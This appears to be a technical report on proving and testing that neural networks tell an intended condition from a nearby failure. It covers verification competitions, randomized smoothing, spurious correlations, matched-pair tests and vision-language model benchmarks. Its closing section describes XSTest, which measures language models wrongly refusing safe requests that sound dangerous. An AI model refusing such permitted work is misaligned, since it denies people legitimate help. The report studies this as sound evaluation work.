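The distance ‖v − u‖ can be measured in several ways. For images with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any pixel, the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that change. Researchers often call a proof of local robustness a *certificate*.

One certificate can cover far more images than any test. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are about 10^1,466 variants.

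### How a verifier proves sameness

An example network has one input, t, and two neurons. Each neuron is a *ReLU*, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

h₁ = ReLU(t − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(t − 2)

score = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5

The network reports "runway" if the score is positive. At t = 3 the score is 1.5. To prove that the network reports "runway" for every t from 2 to 4, a verifier can pass the whole range through it at once, a method called *bound propagation*.

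1. t − 3 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. t − 2 lies between 0 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The score is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything. It combines h₂ = 0, which happens only at t = 2, with h₁ = 1, which happens only at t = 4. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range at t = 3, where the first neuron switches on.

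4. For t from 2 to 3, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at least 0, so the score is at least 0.5.
5. For t from 3 to 4, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 1, so the score is again at least 0.5.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This kind of splitting is called *branch and bound*. In the worst case, each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could require more than a billion cases.

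Good verifiers avoid many splits by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. In this range, h₁ is at most (t − 2)/2 and h₂ equals t − 2. The score is therefore at least (t − 2)/2 + 0.5, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.5 without any split.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared sets of questions. Each question specifies a network, a range of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. The verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample within that limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 competition, whose main track had 16 sets of questions. The main track grew to 24 sets in 2026.

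The 2026 results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best of 13 tools, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
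|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 0 | 36 |
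| Photo classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is, partly because the questions differ in how much they let the input change. Some questions about VGGNet-16 let only one pixel change. The transformer questions let every pixel change, but only by one brightness level out of 255. In a set about cameras on indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

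Training a network to be robust over a larger radius lowers its accuracy. For one set of questions, the proposer trained photo classifiers on CIFAR-10. A network trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels was right on 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN could certify the right answer on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

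A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools received a penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. A false claim of proof can escape a penalty if no other tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and the competition had no independent way to confirm the extra ones. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

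### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* provides certificates without analysing individual neurons, so it works for larger networks. It replaces the network f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times and returns the answer that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer under noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

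R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. Moving the image by a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. R is the smallest distance at which the two values could become equal.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. Within that distance, one greyscale pixel can change from black to white, but two can't, because the distance would be √2, or about 1.41.

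On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. The guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because engineers must estimate pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies.

### Why a certificate is not evidence of discrimination

A network that gives the same answer to every input is locally robust at every radius. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses such a network to show that robustness alone is not enough. The two-neuron network above is an example. Its score is 0.5 for every t below 2, rises to 1.5 at t = 3 and stays there, so it reports "runway" for every input. Under randomized smoothing, a constant network has pA = 1 and pB = 0, which makes R infinite.

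The certified answer can also be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* measures an attack's strength by the radius around the altered image within which the smoothed classifier is certified to keep giving the wrong answer.

Suppose the network correctly reports x for an image u, and an image v of the failure condition y lies within ε of u. A certificate at u guarantees that f(v) = f(u), so the network reports x for v too. This proves that the system misses this case of y and fails even the weak form of alternative-sensitivity, which only requires it not to report x. If every y image is farther than ε from u, the certificate gives no information about y. It can still support adherence, because it shows that the network still reports x after small changes to an x image.

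For example, suppose workers have closed a runway by painting a large cross on it. From far away, the cross covers 20 pixels of a greyscale image and brightens each by 0.2. The image is then at an ℓ2 distance of √(20 × 0.2²), or about 0.89, from an image of the same runway without the cross. If the smoothed network has a certificate of radius 1.16 on the image of the open runway, it is certified to give both images the same label.

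Researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases that the network gets right and that have a certificate. This is more informative than robustness alone, but like ordinary accuracy, it can be high for a network that always reports "runway" if taxiways are rare in the test set. Certificates help show that the network distinguishes runways from taxiways only if engineers obtain them for both. A certificate for "runway" around one picture and one for "taxiway" around another together prove that the network separates those two neighbourhoods.

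### Experiments on excessive invariance

*Excessive invariance* is a network's failure to respond to changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in ImageNet or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective.

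The 2019 paper demonstrates the problem with two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere a point was on. It ignored ten of the 500 coordinates but was still right on nearly 100% of the test points. Attacks that kept a point on the inner sphere couldn't change the classifier's answer. But changing only the ignored coordinates could move any inner point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still labeled it "inner". A test that only looked for changed answers among inner points would have missed this error.

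Jacobsen and colleagues then altered digits from MNIST. For each digit, they searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, after small rotations, shifts and resizing. They either copied over a few pixels that distinguished the two digits, on average 26 of 784, or blended the two images without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Forty people took part in a study of 100 digits altered in each way. For 48 of the copied-pixel images and 14 of the blended ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. The paper also gives success rates of 55% and 21%, which seem to count any image for which a new digit got the most votes.

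On the copied-pixel images that people relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 54% of the time, and a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed 38% of the time. This fits the claim that robustness makes the problem worse, although another robust network agreed 58% of the time. The blended images are weaker evidence for that claim. Every network, including the ordinary one, failed on nearly all of them, so robustness training can't be the only cause.

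In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered 100 digits within that limit, and people agreed on a new label for 37% of the images made by an algorithm and 88% of those made by hand. The network agreed with people on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones, close to the 63% and 12% for which people had not agreed on a new label. This is as expected if the network kept its original answers, which the certificates guarantee for most images.

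Choosing a better radius does not solve the problem in general. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular x image into a y image. Some harmless changes, such as shifting the whole picture slightly, may be larger than ε*. A network certified to a radius smaller than ε* may still fail after those harmless changes, while one certified to a larger radius must misclassify the nearest y image as x. A distance that always places x images closer to each other than to any y image would avoid both problems, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

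Ordinary distances can be a very poor measure of whether a photograph's content has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a picture of a tennis ball almost imperceptibly at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry took a distance of only 23.2. Both distances are more than 40 times the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet, so a certificate of that size would not make a network miss the strawberry. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is not yet apparent on such tasks, because nobody could train networks to be robust over large enough distances. On MNIST, however, they found that even networks robust to changes below 0.1 per pixel were more vulnerable than undefended ones.

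Tramèr and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which adds altered training images with their correct labels, as a possible remedy for both kinds of error. In the 2026 competition, most questions about image classifiers were still about whether the classifier gives the same answer within a fixed distance of an image. These distances were mostly far below 0.4, so the certificates are less likely to guarantee that the classifier misses a change in the correct label, but they also cover fewer harmless changes.

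### Specifying both conditions

To prove that a network tells x from y, engineers have to specify which inputs are x, which are y, and what the network must report for each. This is feasible for ACAS Xu, the collision-advice system in the competition, because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. A specification can give a range for each input and the advice that is acceptable within those ranges. It can also require different advice in neighbouring ranges, so a network that always gives the same advice would not meet it.

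Nobody can write down a similar range of pixel values that contains all pictures of taxiways and nothing else. Kawamoto (2020) likewise points out in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* that no mathematical definition determines whether an image shows a panda.

Engineers can instead specify y by examples and prove that the network has low confidence near them. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|d|)), where d is the difference between their scores. If bound propagation shows that |d| is at most 0.4 for every image within ε of a taxiway picture, the network's confidence on those images is at most 60%. A system that requires 90% confidence to answer will therefore abstain on all of them.

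This proves only the weak form of alternative-sensitivity, so the engineers also need evidence that the network is confident on runways. If a runway picture lies within ε of the taxiway picture, the proof implies that the network will raise a false alarm on it. The proof also doesn't limit the network's confidence on any y that the engineers have no example of, such as a closed runway.

### Proofs over generated scenes

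Another approach is to describe scenes by a few physical quantities, such as an aircraft's position, and use a second network to generate the image that a camera might record. Engineers connect the output of this *generative model* to the network they want to verify and treat the two as one network. The verifier then works with ranges of positions instead of ranges of pixels.

One set of questions in the competition uses a generator network that draws a vehicle, given its distance from the camera and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The specification requires different answers to different scenes, since a network that always reported ten metres would fail when the vehicle was much nearer or farther away. The best tools produced 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples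 for 21 questions.

However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it makes every vehicle too small and the second network learned from such images, the estimates could match the inputs and still be wrong for images from a real camera. A specification that omits y leaves a similar gap. If the generator never learned to produce a fallen motorcycle, none of its inputs yields one, and the proof holds however the network responds to real motorcycles. Adding an input that switches between cars and motorcycles would let engineers specify both, provided that the generator renders both realistically.

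Ladner and colleagues also describe questions from work by Katz and colleagues (2021) about a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The taxiway is the intended condition. The generator draws the view using the aircraft's distance to the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Having four inputs instead of thousands of pixels probably helped.

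These proofs show that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, but not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Sasaki and colleagues, who reported on another verification competition in 2026, distinguish such *open-loop* questions about a network from *closed-loop* questions about how the whole system behaves over time.

A closed-loop proof can use the linear formula. Suppose each command moves the aircraft towards the centre line by half its current distance, with an error of up to 0.4 metres either way.

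1. The aircraft starts at most 2 metres from the line.
2. After one command it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.4 metres away.
3. After two commands it is at most 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 metres away.
4. The limit keeps shrinking towards 0.8 metres, so the aircraft never goes more than 2 metres from the line.

To meet this specification, a controller has to steer right when the aircraft is left of the line and left when it is right of the line, so one that always gave the same command would fail. The proof therefore shows that the controller tells those two conditions apart. It assumes that the generator draws the right view for each position, that the surroundings stay within the chosen range, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough.

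It also assumes there is only one centre line. At a fork, the camera image shows two lines, and the aircraft must follow the one on its assigned route. If the generator draws only straight taxiways, the specification does not include forks. The proof would still be correct for straight taxiways, but the aircraft could follow the wrong line at a fork.

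## Matched-pair tests and spurious correlations

Engineers can test whether a network tells x from y using only examples, without the formula for each condition that a proof requires. They usually set aside part of their data before training and use this *held-out* set to measure how well the network handles new cases. It comes from the same collection as the training set, so it usually contains the same coincidences.

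### What a held-out test misses

In a well-known story, the US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of forest with tanks and 100 without, trained a network on half of each, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. But it did no better than chance on a new batch of photographs. The original tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

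The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s but finds no original report. In some versions the tanks appear in sunshine, in others under cloud, and in others the network picks up on the time of day or how the film was developed. The page suggests the story grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The tank-recognition project that best fits the story, from the early 1960s, removed overall brightness from its photographs, so it probably couldn't have made this mistake.

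The reasoning in the story is still correct. If a spurious feature agrees with the right answer in a share ρ of cases, a network that uses only this feature has an accuracy of ρ. In the story ρ is 1, so a weather detector and a perfect tank detector both score 100% on the held-out photographs, and no number of extra photographs from the same days would separate them. If ρ is 0.95, the two detectors give different answers on only one photograph in 20. The weather detector then scores 95%, the same as a tank detector that makes random errors on 5% of photographs.

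Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections to detect pneumonia reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same hospitals but only 0.815 on images from a third. Zech and colleagues also showed that a network could identify the source hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient. The pneumonia network may therefore have relied on the hospital, but the drop in AUROC alone doesn't prove this, since patients and equipment differed too.

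DeGrave and colleagues found that their Covid detector relied partly on the space above the shoulders and that its performance fell sharply at new hospitals. They also trained a generative network to make Covid-negative X-rays resemble the positive collection, and vice versa. Among other features, the network changed the text markers on the images, which have nothing to do with the disease.

Even a fixed training set doesn't determine which features a network will use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 photo classifiers on the same images and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks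 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied many times more on pixelated ones. Networks that graded eye disease showed a similar pattern on images from a type of camera absent from training. A team that retrains its landing network therefore has to repeat its tests, even if the data and the held-out score haven't changed.

### Changing the surroundings, then the answer

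Engineers can separate the deciding feature from a spurious one by changing one while keeping the other fixed. For the landing camera, they can do this in both directions:

- Keep the runway and change its surroundings, for example from grass to snow. The right answer stays the same, so the network's answer should too.
- Keep the surroundings and replace the runway with a taxiway. The right answer changes, so the network's answer should too.

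Neither change is enough alone. The table shows how four networks would respond, assuming each is right about the original picture of a runway in grass.

| Network | Runway in snow | Taxiway in grass |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports "runway" | right | wrong |
| Reports "runway" if it detects grass | wrong | wrong |
| Reports "taxiway" if the picture looks unfamiliar | wrong | right |
| Uses the features that distinguish the two strips | right | right |

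A network that always reports "runway" passes every test that changes only the surroundings, just as it gets a robustness certificate of any radius. The network that reacts to unfamiliar pictures passes the other test if the edited taxiway looks unusual, even though it can't tell a taxiway from a snow-covered runway.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) applied the second kind of change to existing test sets. A *contrast set* is a test example plus a few slightly altered versions, most of which have a different right answer from the original. People who knew each dataset well wrote the alterations by hand. Across ten datasets, mostly of text, models did up to 25% worse on the altered examples than on the originals.

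### Scoring by pairs

A matched pair counts as right only if the network answers both of its cases correctly. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain a runway and a taxiway, and that the network is right on 90 runways and 90 taxiways. If its errors all fall in different pairs, it fails 20 pairs and gets 80 right. If every error on a runway coincides with an error on the matching taxiway, it gets 90 right. In general, if a and b are the accuracies on the two sides, the share of pairs fully right is

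at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b.

A monotonous network, which calls every item a runway, gets 50% of the items right but none of the pairs. A network that guesses at random also gets 50% of the items right, but it gets 25% of the pairs. Pair scoring therefore distinguishes two failures that have the same item score.

A correct pair is also direct evidence that the network meets both of Melchior's conditions in one setting. Testers should separately count pairs in which the network gives no answer about the taxiway, since giving no answer meets only the weak form of alternative-sensitivity.

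### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Testers can also compare groups of images without pairing them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created a widely used example called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Agree to Disagree* (2022), the background matches the bird in 95% of training images but only half of test images.

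Bird type and background define four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the network's lowest accuracy on any of them. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until the network fits the training set | 97.3% | 60.0% |
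| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, until the network fits the training set | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The two networks whose training stopped early differ by 0.6 points on average but by 79 points on their worst groups. The average doesn't show this gap because testers weight each group by its share of the training set, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so errors on them barely affect the average.

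*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the network to reduce the error on whichever group currently has the highest error, whereas ordinary training reduces the average error. The two goals hardly differ once a large network fits every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, because the training error is then almost zero in every group. If training stops early, the network still gets some images wrong. Ordinary training then leaves high error rates in the rare groups, which group DRO reduces.

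Later methods did even better. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracies of 89.0% with the same kind of network and 93.6% with a larger one.

A network that gives the same answer for every image scores 0% on two of the four groups, so worst-group accuracy detects it. But the groups contain different birds in different poses, so comparing them is less controlled than comparing matched pairs. Engineers also need to know the spurious feature before they can form the groups.

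### How recent models fare

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far more varied data than Waterbirds, but they still often answer from what is usually true instead of what the picture shows.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, paired ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. GPT-5 was right on 78.3% of the ordinary pictures and 46.7% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, from 81.3% to 31.6%. If each ordinary picture had exactly one altered partner, GPT-5 would have got between 25% and 46.7% of the pairs fully right. (Some pictures had several partners, and the figures are averages over five subject areas.)

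The errors were rarely random. On the altered pictures, GPT-5 gave the usual but wrong answer 51.3% of the time and any other unsuitable answer 2.0% of the time. If x is the ordinary object and y is the altered one, its miss rate is 51.3%. The prompts reminded the models of the usual fact before each question, so the test was harder than ordinary use. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

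Enlarging the relevant part of the picture raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, but the same kind of help did little for most of the open models or made them worse. Showing GPT-5 both pictures together raised its accuracy by 7.8 points, but this made the test easier because the ordinary picture gives a hint about what has changed. A camera in flight won't have a matching picture of the other strip.

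*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen-3B on 197 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an original and an edited copy that changed the number of something, such as an animal's legs. The model counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited copies. For 131 of those 138 originals, it gave the same number after the edit. It was therefore right on 37% of the individual pictures, but it counted both pictures correctly in at most 3% of the pairs.

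Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features that nobody had planted. For example, a model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in sunshine. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 in which a spurious feature seemed to explain the error. For each question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

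All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than random guessing on the original pictures. The best was right on 37.9%, against 40.7% for guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had already failed, and other models tend to make similar errors. The newly generated pictures are fairer evidence. On those with the spurious feature, the best model, o4-mini, was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% on other questions from the same sources.

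Features can also pass the 30-point filter by chance. If a model is right half the time whether or not the feature is present, a test on ten pictures with the feature and ten without will show a gap of at least 30 points about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show that gap about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 features may therefore have little effect.

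Results are worse for dual encoders, which turn pictures and captions into numbers separately and are common in image search. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 of them on 1,776 pairs of pictures that differ by a single edit, such as a tin that is red in one and blue in the other. Each picture has its own caption, and the model scores how well each caption fits each picture. To pass, it must score both correct combinations higher than both wrong ones. A model that scores at random passes one time in six, because there are six ways to choose the top two of four scores, and none of the 22 models did better than that.

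A model that didn't register the edit would score below chance, because it would compute the same numbers for both pictures, prefer the same caption for both, and so fail the test. (The section on evidence from inside the network also discusses such image pairs.) The same models had scored well on earlier benchmarks, whose paired pictures differed in 97% of their pixels on average, compared with 8% in CompoSET. They could have matched captions to those pictures using differences unrelated to the property being tested.

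### Finding the pairs

A person who knows the task can write pairs by hand, as Gardner and colleagues' annotators did. This gives good control, but it takes time and the pairs are limited to what that person thinks of. People who test language models use the same method to write pairs of prompts.

Image generators now do much of the editing. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) starts with a picture and a multiple-choice question. A model picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and writes an instruction for that edit. It must reject options that would need a new camera angle, depend on tiny details or leave two plausible answers. An image editor then carries out the instruction. The editor succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 pictures, and the process cost about 643 yuan in total, or roughly 0.15 yuan per edited picture.

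Some matched pairs can be made without a generator. Sun and colleagues took two kinds of MRI image of the same slice of a patient's brain and copied the tumour region from one into the other, which kept the patient, the slice and the tumour's shape the same. The model had to detect that the tumour no longer matched its surroundings.

#### Searching for the boundary

Engineers can also search for the point where a system starts to fail. Riccio and Tonella (2020) built a tool for this, DeepJanus, which they describe in *Model-based exploration of the frontier of behaviours for deep learning system testing*. For a self-driving car in a simulator, it works roughly like this:

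1. Generate roads from a few control points.
2. Move the points slightly to make similar roads, and run the car on each.
3. Keep pairs of very similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other.
4. Continue, favouring pairs that differ from those already found.

For a well-trained driving system, almost all of these pairs contained roads that no civil engineer would build. Many of the roads were realistic when the system was poorly trained, which pointed to serious faults.

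The car should stay in its lane on both roads, so these pairs show where it fails to, but not that the system can distinguish one condition from another. To test that ability in the landing camera, engineers could change a simulated runway into a taxiway step by step and check whether the network's answer changes at the same step as the correct answer.

#### Finding groups of failures automatically

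If engineers have plenty of labelled images but don't know where the network fails, they can look for features that its errors share. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, present a method called Barlow:

1. Run the images through a second network, trained to resist small changes, and record its internal features. People can usually interpret these more easily than an ordinary network's features.
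2. Select the 20 features that give the most information about whether the first network is wrong.
3. Build a small decision tree that uses these features to separate groups with many errors from groups with few.
4. Show an engineer pictures that explain each feature.

A standard photo classifier got 30.9% of purses wrong. When a feature that seemed to detect buckles was weak, the error rate was 41.8%, and these purses accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. When the classifier labelled a picture "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when a feature for dog collars was weak.

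Singla and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Purses without buckles might also be smaller, or photographed from odd angles. Engineers can check whether the buckle matters by removing it from a picture of a purse and changing nothing else. In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners, all could describe the features behind at least one of the two groupings they examined, and 10 could describe both. Their most popular remedy was to collect more data.

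*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the failures in sentences instead. The method splits images into hard and easy sets, usually by how confident the network is, and groups similar images within each set into clusters. It then compares each hard cluster with the most similar easy cluster and picks sentences, such as "taken at night", that fit the hard cluster better.

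They tried this on a network trained to label the parts of street scenes in daylight and clear weather. On one new dataset, the two best versions of the method chose sentences that named a real weakness 71% of the time on average. On another, the best version did so 38% of the time. In the main experiments, no version found more than half of the known weaknesses in any of the three street datasets.

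Sorting images by confidence can miss the failures that matter here. If a network confidently reports "runway" for every taxiway, the method groups the taxiways with the easy images, which aren't searched for failures. Csurka and colleagues can sort by actual errors instead, but this requires knowing the right answers.

### When the edit leaves traces

An image editor may change more than the tester asked for. It may blur a texture, shift the colours or leave a pattern that people don't notice. A good network might then fail on the edited taxiway only because of the blur. A bad one might answer correctly just by detecting the edits, since every taxiway in the test is an edited picture and every runway is an original photograph. Sun and colleagues admit that, despite their checks, they can't fully rule out that editing artefacts affected their results.

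One response is to put both sides through the same process. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has the image model redraw the ordinary pictures too, without changing the right answer, so that both sides share the model's style. CompoSET's original pictures also come from an image generator.

Another check is to measure how the editor alters a picture when told to preserve its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes pictures reproduced this way. If the landing network recognises a runway in the original photograph but not in such a copy, traces left by the editor are affecting its answers. If it handles the copies well and fails only when the runway becomes a taxiway, traces are a less likely explanation for the failure.

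Testers can also check where the change occurred. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region the edit should affect, aligns the two pictures to correct small distortions, and accepts the pair only if enough has changed inside the region and little outside it. This catches a moved tree or a new shadow, but not an unnatural texture on the taxiway itself, which lies inside the marked region.

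### When the altered case is not a fair test

Sometimes the edited picture doesn't show what the tester intended. Image generators learn from the same kind of pictures as the models under test, so they may share their bias toward what is common. Someone who requests a dog with five legs may get one with four. The test would then mark the correct answer, "four", as an error. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports many rejected edits and finds them consistent with this bias, though some were merely ambiguous or of poor quality.

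Human review is the usual remedy. Delisle and Perona checked every pair and discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts, or 22.4%. If they had kept these pairs and none had been usable, even a perfect model might have scored only about 78%. But they discarded 41% of the edits that added or removed an object, so the remaining pairs of that kind may over-represent changes that are easy for the generator to draw. A condition that the generator can't draw at all will be missing from the test, and engineers will need real photographs of it.

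In simulated tests, engineers can write rules for which scenarios are valid, such as a limit on how sharply a real road can bend. A failure in an invalid scenario doesn't count against the system. Engineers need evidence for these rules, because a rule that excludes a rare but real road also hides any failure on it.

### When nobody thought of the alternative

A matched pair tests only the difference its maker chose. Waterbirds tests backgrounds, but each of its groups also contains several species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group and kept the same four groups. Most of the existing methods it compared then had clearly lower worst-group accuracy. Their original scores had depended on a mix of species that the group labels don't record.

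Testers can respond by making more kinds of edit. CompoSET has 16 kinds and about 22 edited pictures for each scene, so testers can see whether a model fails on certain scenes or on certain changes. Some edits swap a property between two objects, such as by turning a red tin and a blue bottle into a blue tin and a red bottle. Both pictures contain something red, so a model can't pass by checking for red, a shortcut that a tester might not have considered.

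Training on many spurious features might also teach a model to resist new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on generated pictures for some of their features and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. This drop suggests that the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers, which were always wrong in the training pictures. Testing it on pairs in which the obvious answer is right in one case and wrong in the other would help to distinguish this habit from resistance to spurious features.

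Automatic discovery can find a weakness that nobody suspected, but only if the evidence is already in the material it is given. Barlow needs images of the failure and a feature that responds to it. The method of Csurka and colleagues can choose only from sentences that someone supplies. If the images include no closed runway and no sentence mentions one, neither method will lead anyone to test the landing camera on a runway with a cross painted on it.

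## Tests of language models, agents and robots

A *language model* is a network that writes text in reply to text, and an *agent* is a language model that can also run programs and use other tools. Neither has a fixed list of answers such as "runway" and "taxiway", and nobody can list everything that people will ask of them. Testers therefore define the two conditions by the task. The intended condition, x, is a task that the system is able and allowed to do as given. The nearby failure condition, y, is the same task with a small change that makes the system unable to do it or not allowed to.

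The right response to y depends on how it differs from x. The system should ask for a fact missing from a question, point out a contradiction in a task, and refuse a task that isn't permitted. Testers have to count both misses (y tasks that the system carries out anyway) and false alarms (x tasks that it refuses).

### Safe and unsafe requests in similar words

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model can learn to react to alarming words rather than to actual danger. *XSTest* (2023) checks for this with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe questions. The unsafe questions are minimal edits of safe ones, as in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model that complied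 with every request would get a perfect score.

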